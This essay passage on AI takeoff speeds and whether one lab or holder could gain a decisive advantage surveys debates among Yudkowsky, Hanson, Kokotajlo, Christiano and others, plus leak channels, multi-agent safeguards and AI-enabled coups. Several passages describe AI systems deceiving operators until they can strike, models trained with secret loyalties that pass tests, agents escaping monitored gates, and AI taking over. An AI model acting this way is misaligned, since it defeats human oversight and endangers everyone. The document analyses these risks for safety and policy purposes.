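Yudkowsky had defended a more extreme version in 2008, in a long debate with Robin Hanson on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. He expected a jump in ability inside one project, taking weeks or hours. Hanson expected progress to be spread across many projects that traded and copied improvements.

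Yudkowsky's evidence for speed came partly from human evolution. Natural selection took hundreds of millions of years to get from the first brains to those of apes, but only a few million more to produce people who could build cities and rockets. A modest change in the brain had enormously increased what its owners could do, and Yudkowsky inferred that a modest improvement in an AI's design might do the same for the AI.

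He also pointed out that human inventors have improved their tools, schools and methods but have never been able to redesign their own brains. An AI that could rewrite its own program would make itself a better inventor, and the improved version could then do the next rewrite better.

To show how such a loop could run away, he used the example of the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942 by stacking uranium and graphite in layers. Each splitting atom releases neutrons that can split others, and the reaction's growth depends on *k*, the average number of new splittings that each one causes. If *k* is below 1, the reaction dies away. At 1.0006, the value the team reached, the reaction doubled in intensity every two minutes. Adding one more layer was enough to take *k* above 1, and without control rods the reaction would have kept growing.

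The reactor shows that steady work can produce a sudden result once a feedback loop passes a threshold. It isn't evidence that AI research has such a threshold, or that one project would reach it well ahead of its rivals.

Yudkowsky's argument for a local jump has held up less well than his argument for a fast one. He doubted that projects would keep level by sharing parts, because he thought the parts of one AI would be of little use in another with a different design. The leading labs now build their language models on variants of one design, the transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017, so an idea that works in one lab will often work in another. Training a leading model also takes a vast number of chips, which makes it hard for a small, unknown team to surprise everyone, but a lab that already has the chips could still make a fast jump.

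### What three months are worth

The effect of speed on a lead is easy to calculate. Suppose a project's capability doubles every *d* months and a rival follows the same path *L* months later. The leader is then 2^(*L*/*d*) times as capable as the rival. For a lead of three months, the formula gives:

| Doubling time, *d* | Leader's capability relative to the rival's |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.2 times |
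| 6 months | 1.4 times |
| 3 months | 2 times |
| 1 month | 8 times |
| Half a month | 64 times |

The lead is three months in every row. When progress is slow, customers might barely notice the difference between the two systems. When capability doubles every month, the same three months contain three doublings, so the leader is eight times as capable.

If the doubling time suddenly falls from 12 months to 1, the leader enters the fast period first. Its advantage grows from 1.2 times to 8 times over the next three months, while the rival is still improving at the old pace. Once the rival speeds up too, the ratio stays at 8, so a leader that wanted to act on its advantage would then gain little by waiting.

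The formula assumes that the rival learns nothing from the leader. If the rival could copy each advance a month after the leader made it, the effective lead would be one month and the ratio 2. The formula also assumes that both projects have enough computing power to follow the same path. If the rival had fewer chips, it might double only every two months while the leader doubled every month, and the gap would keep growing. With more chips, it might eventually overtake the leader.

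Power also does not increase in fixed proportion to capability. An AI that does eight times as much useful research as its competitor does not give its owner eight times as many ships, because factories still have to build them.

### Kokotajlo's argument for a slow takeoff

A slower takeoff might still leave one project far ahead. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI and now directs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation, argued this in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019). He started from Paul Christiano's expectation that the arrival of advanced AI would resemble the Industrial Revolution, but be 10 to 100 times faster. Kokotajlo gave at least a 30 per cent chance that a single project or AI would become able to take over such a world.

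Kokotajlo began his argument with military history. In chess, a player rated 400 Elo points above an opponent wins about 90 per cent of the time, and he guessed that Germany in 1939 would have been about 400 points stronger than the whole world of 1910. He also argued that warships changed so fast in the nineteenth century that one ship of a new type could defeat an entire fleet of the old. He concluded that a country 30 years ahead of everyone else could have conquered the world. If history ran 10 times faster, a lead of three years should be enough, and if it ran 100 times faster, about four months should be.

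No country got 30 years ahead during the Industrial Revolution, so Kokotajlo had to explain why an AI project might gain an equivalent lead. He imagined projects that discover ideas and either publish them or keep them secret. Each project can use all the public ideas as well as its own secrets, so the one with the most secrets has the most ideas to work with and can lead even if the rest of the world combined discovers more.

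One objection is that secrets leak. Spies and entrepreneurs smuggled early industrial technology out of Britain despite the country's efforts to stop them. Kokotajlo replied that a whole economy leaks much more than one company. He expected research to speed up far more than spying, because spying would still rely on much the same people and institutions as today. Even with spies inside the Manhattan Project, the Soviet Union took four more years to make a bomb. He also didn't think a project would have to sell its discoveries to survive, since DeepMind had gone years without a profit while its parent company covered the losses.

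Other projects could still form a coalition against the leader. Kokotajlo thought this would be harder than organising a trade embargo, because AI research depends on a few gifted people talking face to face. He added that a successful coalition would itself be a kind of project and might gain a decisive advantage.

A few months later he decided that a central step was wrong. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he explained that he had confused a lead measured in secret ideas with a lead measured in time. If a project has 30 ideas that its rival lacks, and the rival finds ten a year, the rival needs three years to catch up. If the rival starts finding 100 a year, it needs less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the leader would now need 300 secret ideas.

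Kokotajlo compared the projects to two identical cars joining a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the second car is always three seconds behind. The projects behave this way if each relies on its own discoveries. But if 90 per cent of the leader's new ideas come from public research, it is as though a strong wind were pushing both cars equally, so the distance between them grows only slightly and the time between them shrinks a lot.

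The correction changes the calculation above, which held the lead at three months while the doubling time fell. If the doubling time falls from 12 months to 1 and the lead shrinks in the same proportion, from three months to about a week, the leader is still only 1.2 times as capable as its rival.

Kokotajlo still thought that a corporation doing 30 per cent of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough for a decisive advantage. Christiano agreed that a major country might pull ahead and win a war easily, but did not think a company could. Kokotajlo answered that a company could take control from the inside, without fighting its government, through lobbying and activism assisted by its technology. He usually imagined that the AI would already have taken control of the company.

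He did not expect a human group to take over the world. A project that had made its AI safe could instead help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised AGI projects. He was more afraid that the leading project's AI would act on goals of its own.

### When AI does the research

Kokotajlo's correction is weakest for a lab whose own AI does nearly all its research. Much less of that lab's progress would come from public discoveries, so its lead over a similar lab would no longer shrink automatically. The strongest current version of the argument therefore concerns a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software so quickly that progress accelerates even without more or better chips. Software here includes training methods, synthetic data and ways of getting more out of a finished model.

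Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson examined this possibility for Forethought in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Full automation would speed up research, but the pace might not keep increasing. Each discovery adds to the research effort available for the next one, but discoveries also get harder because the easiest are made first. Whether progress accelerates depends on which effect is stronger.

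Researchers express the balance as *r*, the number of times software doubles for each doubling of the total research effort put into it. The threshold is 1, as it was for *k* in Fermi's reactor. If *r* is above 1, each doubling of software takes less time than the last. If *r* is exactly 1, progress continues at a steady exponential rate, and if it is below 1, each doubling takes longer.

The condition follows from a standard model of research. Let *A* be the efficiency of the software and *E* the research effort. The growth rate of *A* is proportional to

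*E*^λ / *A*^β

where λ measures how much extra effort speeds up research and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. The ratio λ/β is *r*. In Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, full automation means that the effort is the efficiency of the AI multiplied by a fixed stock of computing power, *c*, so that *E* = *cA*. Substituting this into the model makes the growth rate proportional to *A*^(λ − β). It rises as *A* rises only if λ is greater than β, which is the same as *r* being greater than 1. Taken literally, the mathematics then sends *A* to infinity in a finite time. A real system would reach physical limits first.

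Small differences in *r* have large effects. Suppose that doubling the effort doubles the speed of research (λ = 1) and that the first doubling of software after automation takes six months. Ten doublings, or about a thousandfold improvement, would take:

| *r* | Each doubling, compared with the one before | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Takes twice as long | About 510 years |
| 1 | Takes the same time | 5 years |
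| 1.2 | Takes 11% less time | About 3 years |
| 2 | Takes 29% less time | About 20 months |

The human population once grew in this accelerating way. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, note that the population took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million but only 40 years to double from 3.2 billion, because more people also meant more ideas for producing food. Population growth has since slowed, and they expect any acceleration in AI to end too, as the remaining improvements run out.

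The evidence puts *r* close to the threshold. Davidson and colleagues cite estimates of about 1.4 for the efficiency of training image-recognition systems, 0.8 for computer chess and 3.5 for programs that solve logical problems. Davidson and Thomas Houlden separately estimate 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Eth and Davidson considered anything between 0.5 and 2 reasonable after allowing for the computing power that experiments need. Davidson and colleagues put the probability that the software loop alone would accelerate at about 50 per cent if nobody chose to slow it down.

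The disagreement is largely about whether a shortage of computing power for experiments would hold back progress. A lab with a million AI researchers but no more chips than before might have plenty of new ideas and no way to test most of them. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek to estimate how far extra researchers can make up for scarce computing power. One version of its model suggests that researchers can replace computing power quite easily, while another, which accounts for the growing size of experiments at the frontier, suggests that they hardly can. The result therefore depends on whether AI researchers could learn what they need from small experiments. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, an essay on the EA Forum, says that experts disagree wildly on the question and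 calls for experiments to help resolve it.

Hardware could provide further feedback loops, with AI designing better chips and robots building the factories that make them. Davidson and colleagues think these loops are more likely to accelerate than the software loop. They put the probability at about 65 per cent for chip design, 80 per cent for chip production, and 90 per cent for software and both hardware loops together. But the hardware loops depend on companies such as Nvidia and TSMC, which supply many customers, so better chips would help several labs at once unless one lab or government controlled the supply. Software improvements are easier for a lab to keep to itself, so they matter most to the claim that a single lab will pull away.

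### Hassabis's answer

Hassabis considers a runaway lead possible but unlikely. In a June 2025 WIRED interview, Steven Levy asked him about former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt's view that if China reached AGI first, it would use the technology to extend its lead. Hassabis said that this was unknown. In a "hard takeoff" scenario, he said, an AGI would be extremely fast at programming its successors, and a slight lead might become a very large one within days. He guessed that the change would be more incremental, and that digital intelligence would take perhaps another decade or more to affect much of the physical world.

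Hassabis's guess is compatible with a software intelligence explosion, because a lab's models might improve a thousandfold in two years while hospitals, power stations and armies changed much more slowly. Like Mallaby's similar doubt, his guess makes coming second look less damaging, but it is less reassuring about anything an AI could do through computers alone, such as a cyberattack.

### The strategy that follows

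Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, based a national strategy on this argument in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected automated researchers to compress a decade of progress in AI methods into a year or less. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of the series, he argued that this would produce a decisive economic and military advantage, and that the survival of the free world depended on who gained it. He compared it to the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition with weapons roughly a generation ahead of Iraq's won the ground war in about 100 hours. He thought a lead of a year or two in superintelligence, or perhaps only a few months, could produce an equally one-sided outcome.

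*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo published with four co-authors in April 2025, tells such a story month by month. Its leading company, the fictional OpenBrain, starts three to nine months ahead of its competitors and concentrates on AI that can do AI research. By autumn 2027, its systems make about a year's progress in methods every week, and a Chinese project is only two months behind. At that speed, a two-month lead equals eight or nine years of progress at the old rate, so OpenBrain's managers and the American government treat a gap that once mattered little as a question of national survival.

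The scenario helps show how the assumptions fit together, but it is not evidence for them. The speed of automated research and the size of the lead are themselves assumptions of the scenario, and both are among the most disputed points.

Anyone who accepts the argument has a strong reason to protect the leader from theft. In *AI 2027*, Chinese agents steal OpenBrain's best model in February 2027, which erases much of its lead. The thieves still need chips to run the model and skill to improve it, so the theft doesn't make the two sides equal. Aschenbrenner was at least as worried about research secrets as about finished models, because a rival that learned a better training method could get far more from the chips it already had. He wanted much tighter security at the labs well before their systems became decisive.

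A lead can also give a project time for safety work. The project that is three months ahead, with capability doubling every month, could stop for two months to investigate a fault and still be in front, though its advantage would fall from 8 times to 2. But it can't also use those months to pursue supremacy, and it may not know how large its lead is, because a competitor that has gone quiet could be closer than it appears. The two endings of *AI 2027* depend on whether the leading company, OpenBrain, slows down. In one, it keeps racing despite signs that its AI is deceiving it, and the AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other, the company slows down, replaces the suspect system with one it can understand better, and stays ahead.

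OpenBrain stays ahead partly because the government intervenes. The president forces the trailing American companies to give it most of their computing power, raising its share of the world's AI chips from 20 to 50 per cent. Aschenbrenner likewise expected the American government to take charge of AGI development by 2027 or 2028, since he did not believe a start-up could protect or responsibly command such a system. In both cases the single project is partly a product of policy, because officials who expect one project to pull ahead help it to do so.

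The strategy has an obvious weakness, because a Chinese official who accepted Aschenbrenner's argument would have just as much reason to concentrate China's chips in one project, guard its secrets and refuse to slow down. If both governments did this and progress turned out to be gradual, they would have taken on the risks of a race for a decisive advantage that neither could obtain.

Kokotajlo has since turned to planning how to delay superintelligence. In "AI 2040", a roadmap he wrote with many co-authors and discussed on a Lawfare podcast, the United States and China avoid a race by becoming extremely open with each other about AI research. In his earlier model, a lead consists of secret ideas, so this openness would remove it. Neither country would have to trust the other to stay behind, because each could see and use the other's discoveries.

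## The view that several projects will stay near the frontier

Hanson and Christiano both doubt that one project could gather enough secret ideas to leave everyone else behind. Hanson thinks most useful ideas are small and spread quickly. Christiano expects that when someone builds a decisive system, others will already have something nearly as good.

### Many small innovations

Hanson argues that most of a technology's value usually comes from many small advances. A team that makes one usually sells access to pay for its next project, and other teams can then build on the advance. A project that hoards its discoveries can still use everyone else's public ideas, as Kokotajlo points out, but it gives up this income. Hanson compares a single project inventing superintelligence to a medieval blacksmith forging "an industry" by himself and threatening the town with it.

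Yudkowsky had argued that AIs of different designs could not easily exchange what they learned. In *Friendly Projects vs. Products* and other posts from December 2008, Hanson answered that a new technology typically begins in many incompatible styles and then settles on one. Developers who adopt the common style can share improvements, while those who start from scratch fall behind.

Hanson also understood Yudkowsky's scenario as a lone AI going from unimportance to world conquest in a week. He estimated that this would require the AI to improve by more than twenty powers of ten, doubling every two or three hours. Yudkowsky replied that he imagined some years of growth up to a critical point, followed by an improvement of two to six powers of ten (about 7 to 20 doublings) before the AI could build molecular nanotechnology. He thought his argument would hold even if the takeoff lasted two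 years. Hanson's estimate is therefore evidence against only the most extreme version of a runaway lead.

Hanson's historical comparison is more useful. In a 2011 debate with Yudkowsky at the trading firm Jane Street, he described three earlier jumps in the growth of human power. The first humans displaced their closest relatives, who had little chance to copy or trade with them. Farming spread about equally through farmers taking new land and through neighbours copying them and interbreeding with them. Edinburgh gained something from industrialising early, but it depended on a much larger economy, and other places could imitate it. In these cases, the pioneers took a smaller share of the gains when copying and trade were easier.

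Hanson conceded that northern Europe as a whole had come closer to taking over the world. But Europe was a group of competing states, and its example shows that ideas can spread quickly among the leaders while most of the world is left behind.

Another of Hanson's comparisons is much less convincing now than when he made it. In conversation notes published by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (2016), he said that an innovation may let a firm win its own industry but never lets it beat every other firm in the economy. Google's software, for example, gave it a large advantage in its own business but a small one relative to the world. He expected intelligence to be fragmented in the same way. But a single language model can now write programs, translate contracts and explain a medical scan, so one improvement in training may help in many industries at once.

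In 2008 Hanson also dismissed as "pure fantasy" the idea of reaching human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right architecture. Modern language models have come much closer to that than he expected. But he was right that an AI would need to inherit a great deal of what people already know. The models get much of this knowledge from public text, which every lab can access.

Yudkowsky thought that AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 DeepMind program, was evidence against Hanson's view. It was built without anything people had learned about the board game Go, and it quickly became stronger than the programs that had used that knowledge. Hanson answered that one large jump is little evidence of how often large jumps occur, just as one large earthquake hardly changes the expected pattern of earthquakes. He proposed checking whether citations are more concentrated on a few papers in machine learning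 than in other sciences, as they should be if a few breakthroughs account for most of the progress. He expected no great difference.

### A slightly worse version comes first

Christiano's 2018 essay "Takeoff Speeds" argues that a slightly worse version of a machine is easier to build than the machine itself, and that a slightly worse version of a transformative AI would have almost as large an effect. Weaker systems would therefore have changed the world a great deal before the decisive system existed. This argument does not require individual ideas to be small advances.

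Christiano turned this into a forecast that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Output now takes about 25 years to double, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten. Annual growth would have to rise from about 3 per cent to 19 per cent, and stay there for four years, before it reached 100 per cent. Christiano gave about a one-in-three chance to a fast takeoff instead.

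The forecast matters here because whether an AI gives its owner a decisive advantage depends on what rivals have. Christiano thought that even an AI well short of human ability would almost certainly have given its owner a decisive advantage if it had suddenly appeared in 2018. In his scenario, companies and armies would already be using systems almost as good when it appeared. For example, a program able to break into any computer network of 2018 would face networks that a slightly older program had already searched for weaknesses and repaired.

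In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a published exchange about the essay, Yudkowsky objected that a machine with 95 per cent of the technology may have almost none of the effect. He repeated his comparison of apes with humans and added that AlphaFold 2 was accurate enough to start replacing other ways of finding protein shapes, while the first AlphaFold was not. He also argued that an AI that could hide 95 per cent of what it was doing would wait, because its operators might still catch it, while one that could hide everything might strike. He expected regulation to keep weaker AI from affecting the economy much, so output would stay close to its trend until the world abruptly ended.

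Christiano responded to the comparison with apes by arguing that evolution had never selected them for their ability to do science. Developers, he argued, try to make every model useful, so usefulness should rise more smoothly. Yudkowsky replied that this was a reason to doubt the comparison but did not show that AI would improve smoothly.

The economic forecast now looks doubtful if AI progress is as fast as the labs expect. World output is still growing by about 3 per cent a year. If AI begins to write its own successors by 2028, as one lab leader told Mallaby it would, and the economy takes off soon afterwards, there will be no time for output to double over four years first. But the contest between labs depends less on economic growth than on how capable their rivals' systems are. Several labs could have nearly equal systems while most businesses had hardly changed.

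Christiano's argument works only if another project has the slightly worse system. A lab's own previous model is slightly worse than its latest one, but it doesn't make the lab's rivals any stronger if they have nothing like it.

### General ability without a single agent

Both arguments so far allow for each project building a single generally intelligent machine. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) also questioned that idea. He thought researchers had modelled advanced AI too closely on an idealised human decision maker, and proposed looking instead at what AI systems do, which is provide services by performing tasks.

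Under his model, known as comprehensive AI services, a growing collection of systems could eventually perform every task, including the development of new systems. In a 2018 talk at EA Global, an effective altruism conference, Drexler explained that "comprehensive" has the same role in the model's name as "general" has in AGI. One service might suggest a new training method, another might train a model with it, and a third might test the result. AI would then speed up AI research without any machine rewriting itself. Developers could still build agents, but as products for particular purposes.

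In *How Lumpy AI Services?*, a 2019 blog post, Hanson collected the main criticisms. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, expected that once someone could build a single system trained on a whole task, it would outperform a collection of separate parts, as had already happened in computer vision and language. Peter McCluskey, another reader, compared how separate services and a single agent might cure cancer. With services, people would divide the problem into smaller tasks and check each one, which might take hours or months longer than leaving everything to one agent. He worried that the delay could tempt people to use the agent.

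Hanson compared the dispute to a firm's choice between making something and buying it. Firms tend to make the things they must coordinate closely with their main decisions and buy the rest from specialists. Marx and Engels expected capitalism to end in a few enormous monopolies, but Hanson wrote that most scholars now think even unregulated firms would not grow that large. He suspected that people who expect one huge AI are making the same mistake as Marx and Engels.

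Shah's prediction has described the models more accurately, since the leading ones are general systems that handle many tasks. Labs rent out these models as services, and customers build agents on top of them for particular jobs, which is closer to what Drexler predicted. But Drexler's account does not specify who owns the services, so a single company could own them all.

A later version of the idea comes from Google DeepMind, whose founder had once hoped for a single project. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) suggested that AGI might first appear as a "patchwork", a network of agents that together can do whatever people routinely do, though no single agent can. To write a financial report, for instance, one agent could divide up the work, a second find the company's filings, a third extract the figures and a fourth analyse the trends. The first would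 then assemble the report.

Tomašev and colleagues expect cost to encourage this arrangement. A frontier model is an expensive way to do most jobs, so businesses often choose a cheaper model that is good enough, which leaves room for specialized models. Common protocols also make it easier for agents to use the same tools and pass work to one another. The network might gain general capability gradually, or suddenly when someone introduces a better system for dividing up tasks. Either way, people might not notice immediately. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups of agents that regularly solve problems none of their members could solve alone.

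However, the patchwork need not have many owners. Its agents could all be copies of the same model, which Tomašev and colleagues think would make coordination easier, and a million agents might then depend on one lab.

### Safeguards for many agents

Agents that are harmless individually can cause harm together, so checking each one separately would not be enough. Pricing programs, for example, can learn to keep prices high without communicating. Tomašev and colleagues therefore propose that agents trade inside a controlled market, with monitored gates between it and the internet, the banks and critical infrastructure.

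The earlier paper *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) classifies such markets by how permeable they are to the ordinary economy and by whether they are planned or spontaneous. The default is an unplanned, very permeable market, where little separates agents from the ordinary economy. Tomašev and colleagues want people to design the boundary deliberately.

Every agent in the proposed market would have a cryptographic identity tied to a legal owner, and a tamper-proof record would let investigators trace a harmful result to the decision that caused it. Before taking on a risky task, an agent would have to deposit money that it would lose if it behaved maliciously or negligently. Automatic brakes, like those on stock exchanges, would slow or stop trading if activity rose abnormally fast. The system could also quarantine a group of agents that took an unusually large share of the computing power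 or created new agents too quickly.

Tomašev and colleagues add minimum standards for each agent, continuous monitoring by trained people, and outside regulation that includes legal liability and insurance. They assume these safeguards will mostly fail for different reasons, so one catches what another misses. If nearly all the agents, including the AI judges that check their work, ran on the same model, one flaw could get past several safeguards.

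To be useful, the market's agents also have to be able to affect the outside world, and every gate that lets them do so is a possible escape route. A capable system might send more requests than human checkers could read. Safety checks take time and computing power, so careful sellers could lose business to careless ones, much as careful teams lose ground in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Tomašev and colleagues hope that customers will pay more for certified agents, and say that developers should test market designs in narrow settings first. Someone would also have to run the register and control the emergency brake, which would concentrate power again unless several parties shared the job.

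### How a lead leaks

For several labs to remain close, discoveries must pass from one to another even when their owners would rather keep them. The main channels are these:

- **Staff moves.** A researcher who changes jobs cannot lawfully take files, but does remember which experiments worked and which wasted six months. The new employer can avoid repeating the failures. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, refuses to enforce most agreements that forbid employees to join a competitor.
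- **Publication.** A paper gives every reader the method at once. Labs now publish less, and OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 withheld the model's size and training method, partly because of competition. But a product also shows rivals what is possible. OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024 and hid its full reasoning from users. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a similar model and explained how it had trained it.
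- **Distillation.** A developer puts many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. It needs neither the stronger model's parameters nor its original training data. In 2023 a Stanford team used 52,000 examples generated by an OpenAI model to train a small assistant called Alpaca for less than $600. Gudibande and colleagues found in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) that this kind of copying reproduced a stronger model's style much better than its factual accuracy.
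- **Theft.** Trained parameters are computer files, so an intruder or an employee can copy them. In 2023, soon after Meta began sharing its LLaMA model with approved researchers, someone put the parameters online. Thieves can also take knowledge about how to build and run AI systems. In 2024 American prosecutors charged a Google engineer with stealing more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI computing.
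- **Shared chip suppliers.** When Nvidia designs a faster chip, it sells it to many competing labs. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes chips for both Nvidia and Google, and Google supplies computing power to Anthropic, although the two compete. Governments can close this channel, as the United States has tried to do with its restrictions on selling advanced chips to China.

These channels mostly help followers catch up after the leader has made an advance, so they can limit a lead without removing it. They also favour rivals that already have skilled staff and many chips, because a stolen training method is of little use to a group that cannot afford to train a large model.

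### Planning for several labs

If several projects remain near the frontier, one lab's caution protects the world only from that lab's mistakes. Hanson thought the main problem was variation in bias among project leaders, since the most overconfident could do the damage. Suppose each of five labs has a 95 per cent chance of taking enough care, independently of the others. The chance that all five do is 0.95⁵, or about 77 per cent. Making one lab certain to take enough care raises that only to about 81 per cent.

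Common standards directly constrain the least careful lab. If every developer must run the same tests and keep the same protections, the careful ones are at less of a disadvantage. In the race model, the standard sets a minimum for *s*, so no team can improve its chance of winning by going below it.

Rivals will accept such a rule only if they can check that others obey it. Software is easy to hide, but training a frontier model takes many chips and a lot of electricity. Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. The developer would keep records of the training, and inspectors could repeat small parts of it to check the records against the snapshots. They would also track who bought the chips. The method would work less well if it became possible to train a dangerous model on a few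 untracked chips.

Other defences assume that dangerous abilities will spread anyway. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Pilz, Heim and Brown observed that the developers with the most computing power usually discover a new ability first, and that falling costs later bring it within reach of many others. The delay gives everyone else time to prepare. If a frontier model becomes good at finding software flaws, companies can use it to repair their programs before criminals have a similar model. If models begin to help with biological weapons, firms that make DNA to order can screen their customers and the sequences they request. But some attacks may have no adequate defence, in which case the delay only postpones the harm.

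Hanson also suggested that competing projects buy shares in one another. He took the idea from Imperial, a board game in which players are bankers who can buy control of a hostile country instead of fighting it. A lab that owned part of its rival would lose less if the rival won, which would lower enmity, *e*, in the race model. Google has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, but the two companies are still racing. Shares would also be worth little if the winner could ignore the law.

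These measures could reduce the danger from a careless lab, but a world with several AI powers would still have conflicts that technical standards could not settle.

### When AI does the research

Nearly all the evidence that advances spread between projects comes from a time when people did most of the research, and several of the ways they spread could disappear once AI does it. AI systems would not carry knowledge to a competitor by changing jobs, as human researchers do. A lab that needs fewer human scientists has less reason to attract them by letting them publish. It could also keep its best model for internal research, so that rivals could not train their own models on its answers. Yudkowsky has argued that leading countries do not pull far ahead of the rest because knowledge crosses borders, whereas the gains from an AI improving itself could stay inside one project.

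Faster research would make leaks less effective at keeping rivals close, even if discoveries leaked as quickly as they do now, because the leading lab would make more progress before each discovery reached the others. If AI made research ten times faster, a discovery that now takes six months to reach other labs would have to leak in about 18 days to keep the gap from growing.

Christiano replies that slightly worse versions of automated AI research will come first. Before one lab has an AI that can do all its research, several labs should have systems that do half of it, and each will already be using them to develop better ones. Hanson similarly argues that better software helps everyone write software, so one project will pull ahead only if its own feedback loop is much stronger than the combined feedback loop of everyone else.

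A lab that keeps its best model secret instead of selling it also loses revenue to competitors, who can spend it on more chips for research. Theft could also become more damaging, because a thief who copies an AI researcher can run as many copies as the available chips allow, gaining the equivalent of an entire research staff rather than the one person's knowledge that a defecting scientist takes.

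The reply is convincing if automation comes in stages and labs keep paying for their chips by selling their best models. It is much weaker if one lab is rich enough to stop selling, secure enough to prevent theft, and months ahead of its rivals in automating its research. Such a lab would probably still depend on suppliers that also served its rivals, unless a government directed the chips to it, as the president does in *AI 2027*.

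## The view that a single holder of advanced AI is the main danger

If one lab pulled ahead of its rivals, its AI might obey it perfectly. People who fear a single holder of advanced AI would still see a danger, because whoever gives the orders could use the system against everyone else.

### Ruling without helpers

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar explained this fear in detail for Forethought in *AI-enabled coups* (2025). They start from the fact that nobody has ever held power alone. A president who cancels an election needs soldiers to clear the streets, officials to collect taxes and engineers to keep the power stations running. If enough of them refuse, the attempt fails. In Moscow in August 1991, special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed after three days.

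AI could remove this check by doing the helpers' jobs. A commander with armed drones and robots would not have to persuade conscripts to fire on a crowd. The machines would not need to outnumber the army, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other units stood aside. AI could also do the work of thousands of strategists, hackers and weapons designers around the clock, replacing people who might resign or talk to a journalist.

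A leader might order the government's AI systems to put loyalty to him above the law. Officials could see this happening and object, so Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also consider secret loyalties. A developer, or someone who hacked into its network, could train a model to behave lawfully in every test while serving one person's interests. If that model helped build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them. An army that bought the system would be putting an AI that secretly serves someone else into its weapons.

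Exclusive access to advanced AI would make it easier for a small group to seize power. When several labs sell similar models, a legislature or a newspaper can use one to look for signs of a plot. If a lab keeps its best model for internal use, a few executives or officials may be the only people able to direct it, and outsiders may not know what it can do. Those few could then take over the armed forces, build forces of their own, or gradually weaken elections and courts while appearing to act legally.

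The proposed remedies are meant to restore the missing refusals. Developers would train models to refuse to help with a coup, and governments would require military AI to obey the law and would avoid putting large forces under one person's command. Independent teams would examine models for hidden loyalties. Labs would report what their systems can do and how they use their computing power, and would give several public bodies access to the same abilities. Governments could also buy AI from more than one developer, so a single corrupted model would not control everything.

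These measures are easiest to agree on before anyone knows who will hold the strongest system. Afterwards, the people with the most power to enforce the rules may also have the most reason to break them. The argument also depends on extensive automation, because human crews can refuse orders as long as they still operate the tanks and power stations.

A human plot to seize power could also help an AI seize it. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* pointed out that plotters would have to trust the AI to carry out the takeover and could not easily use other people to supervise it. If the AI had goals of its own, the plotters would have removed its last obstacles.

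### The fear inside OpenAI

Some of OpenAI's founders had a similar fear long before Forethought wrote about it. In May 2015, Altman told Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first", according to *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. In 2016, Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him extreme mental stress and complained of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy", according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind 'AI Dictatorship' revealed in emails from 2016*.

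By 2017 OpenAI's founders had concluded that AGI would take billions of dollars' worth of computing, more than they expected to raise as a charity. They agreed to create a for-profit company but disagreed about who would control it. OpenAI (2024) published the emails from these negotiations in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, while Musk was suing the company.

Musk wanted to be chief executive and to own more than half of the company. On 13 September he proposed a board on which he would appoint four members and the other founders would hold three seats. He wrote that he "would unequivocally have initial control of the company", but that this would change quickly, and that he would have only a quarter of the influence on a board of sixteen. But a new member would need the approval of all but one of the existing members, so Musk's four appointees could have kept the board at seven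 for as long as he liked.

A week later, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman wrote to Musk and Altman that they had made a mistake by not raising their concerns sooner. The proposed structure, they told Musk, gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had said he did not want such control, but his conduct in the negotiations had persuaded them that it mattered to him a great deal. They reminded him that OpenAI's goal was "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship", and continued:

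"You are concerned that Demis could create an AGI dictatorship. So do we."

They argued that it was therefore a bad idea to create a structure in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose to. They also told Altman that they did not understand why he wanted the title of chief executive, and asked him whether AGI was really his main motivation and how it connected to his political goals.

Musk answered nine minutes later that he had had enough and that discussions were over. He left OpenAI in February 2018. The struggle led to Altman becoming chief executive, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*.

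OpenAI chose which emails to publish while it was fighting Musk in court, and its *Counterclaims* (2025) gave its own interpretation of them, alleging that the other founders "refused to bow to Musk's demands for control". But the email of 20 September records what Sutskever and Brockman thought years before the lawsuit. It is good evidence of what Hassabis's rivals feared, though it is not evidence that he wanted to rule anyone.

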